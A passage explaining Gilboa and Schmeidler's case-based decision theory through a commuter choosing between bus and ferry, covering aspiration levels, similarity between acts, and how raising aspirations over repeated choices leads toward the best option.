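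She has to supply the aspiration level and the similarities, though, and the ferry's score of zero doesn't estimate how good it is. A commuter would avoid even an excellent ferry if she were content with her usual options, and would board a terrible one if she weren't. Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1997 version also allows for similarity between acts. If she counts each bus trip as half as relevant to the ferry as to the bus, her experience of buses lowers the ferry's score at an aspiration level of 7 from 0 to −0.65. The ferry would still come first.

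Adding up results also favours whatever she has done most often. With an aspiration level of 5 and equal similarities, ten bus trips worth 6 each give the bus ten times the score of an act she has tried once with the same result. Gilboa and Schmeidler describe an alternative that removes this effect by using the similarity-weighted average.

Where the aspiration level comes from matters most in the long run. If it stays at 5, the commuter could take the bus every windy morning and never discover that she likes the ferry better. In 1996 Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that an agent who faces the same problem repeatedly will eventually come to choose the act with the highest expected utility if she starts with high aspirations, or raises them now and then, and otherwise adjusts them towards the best average result she has had so far. This requires many repetitions, which a daily commute provides,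 but the couple hiring a nanny may only get to choose once or twice.
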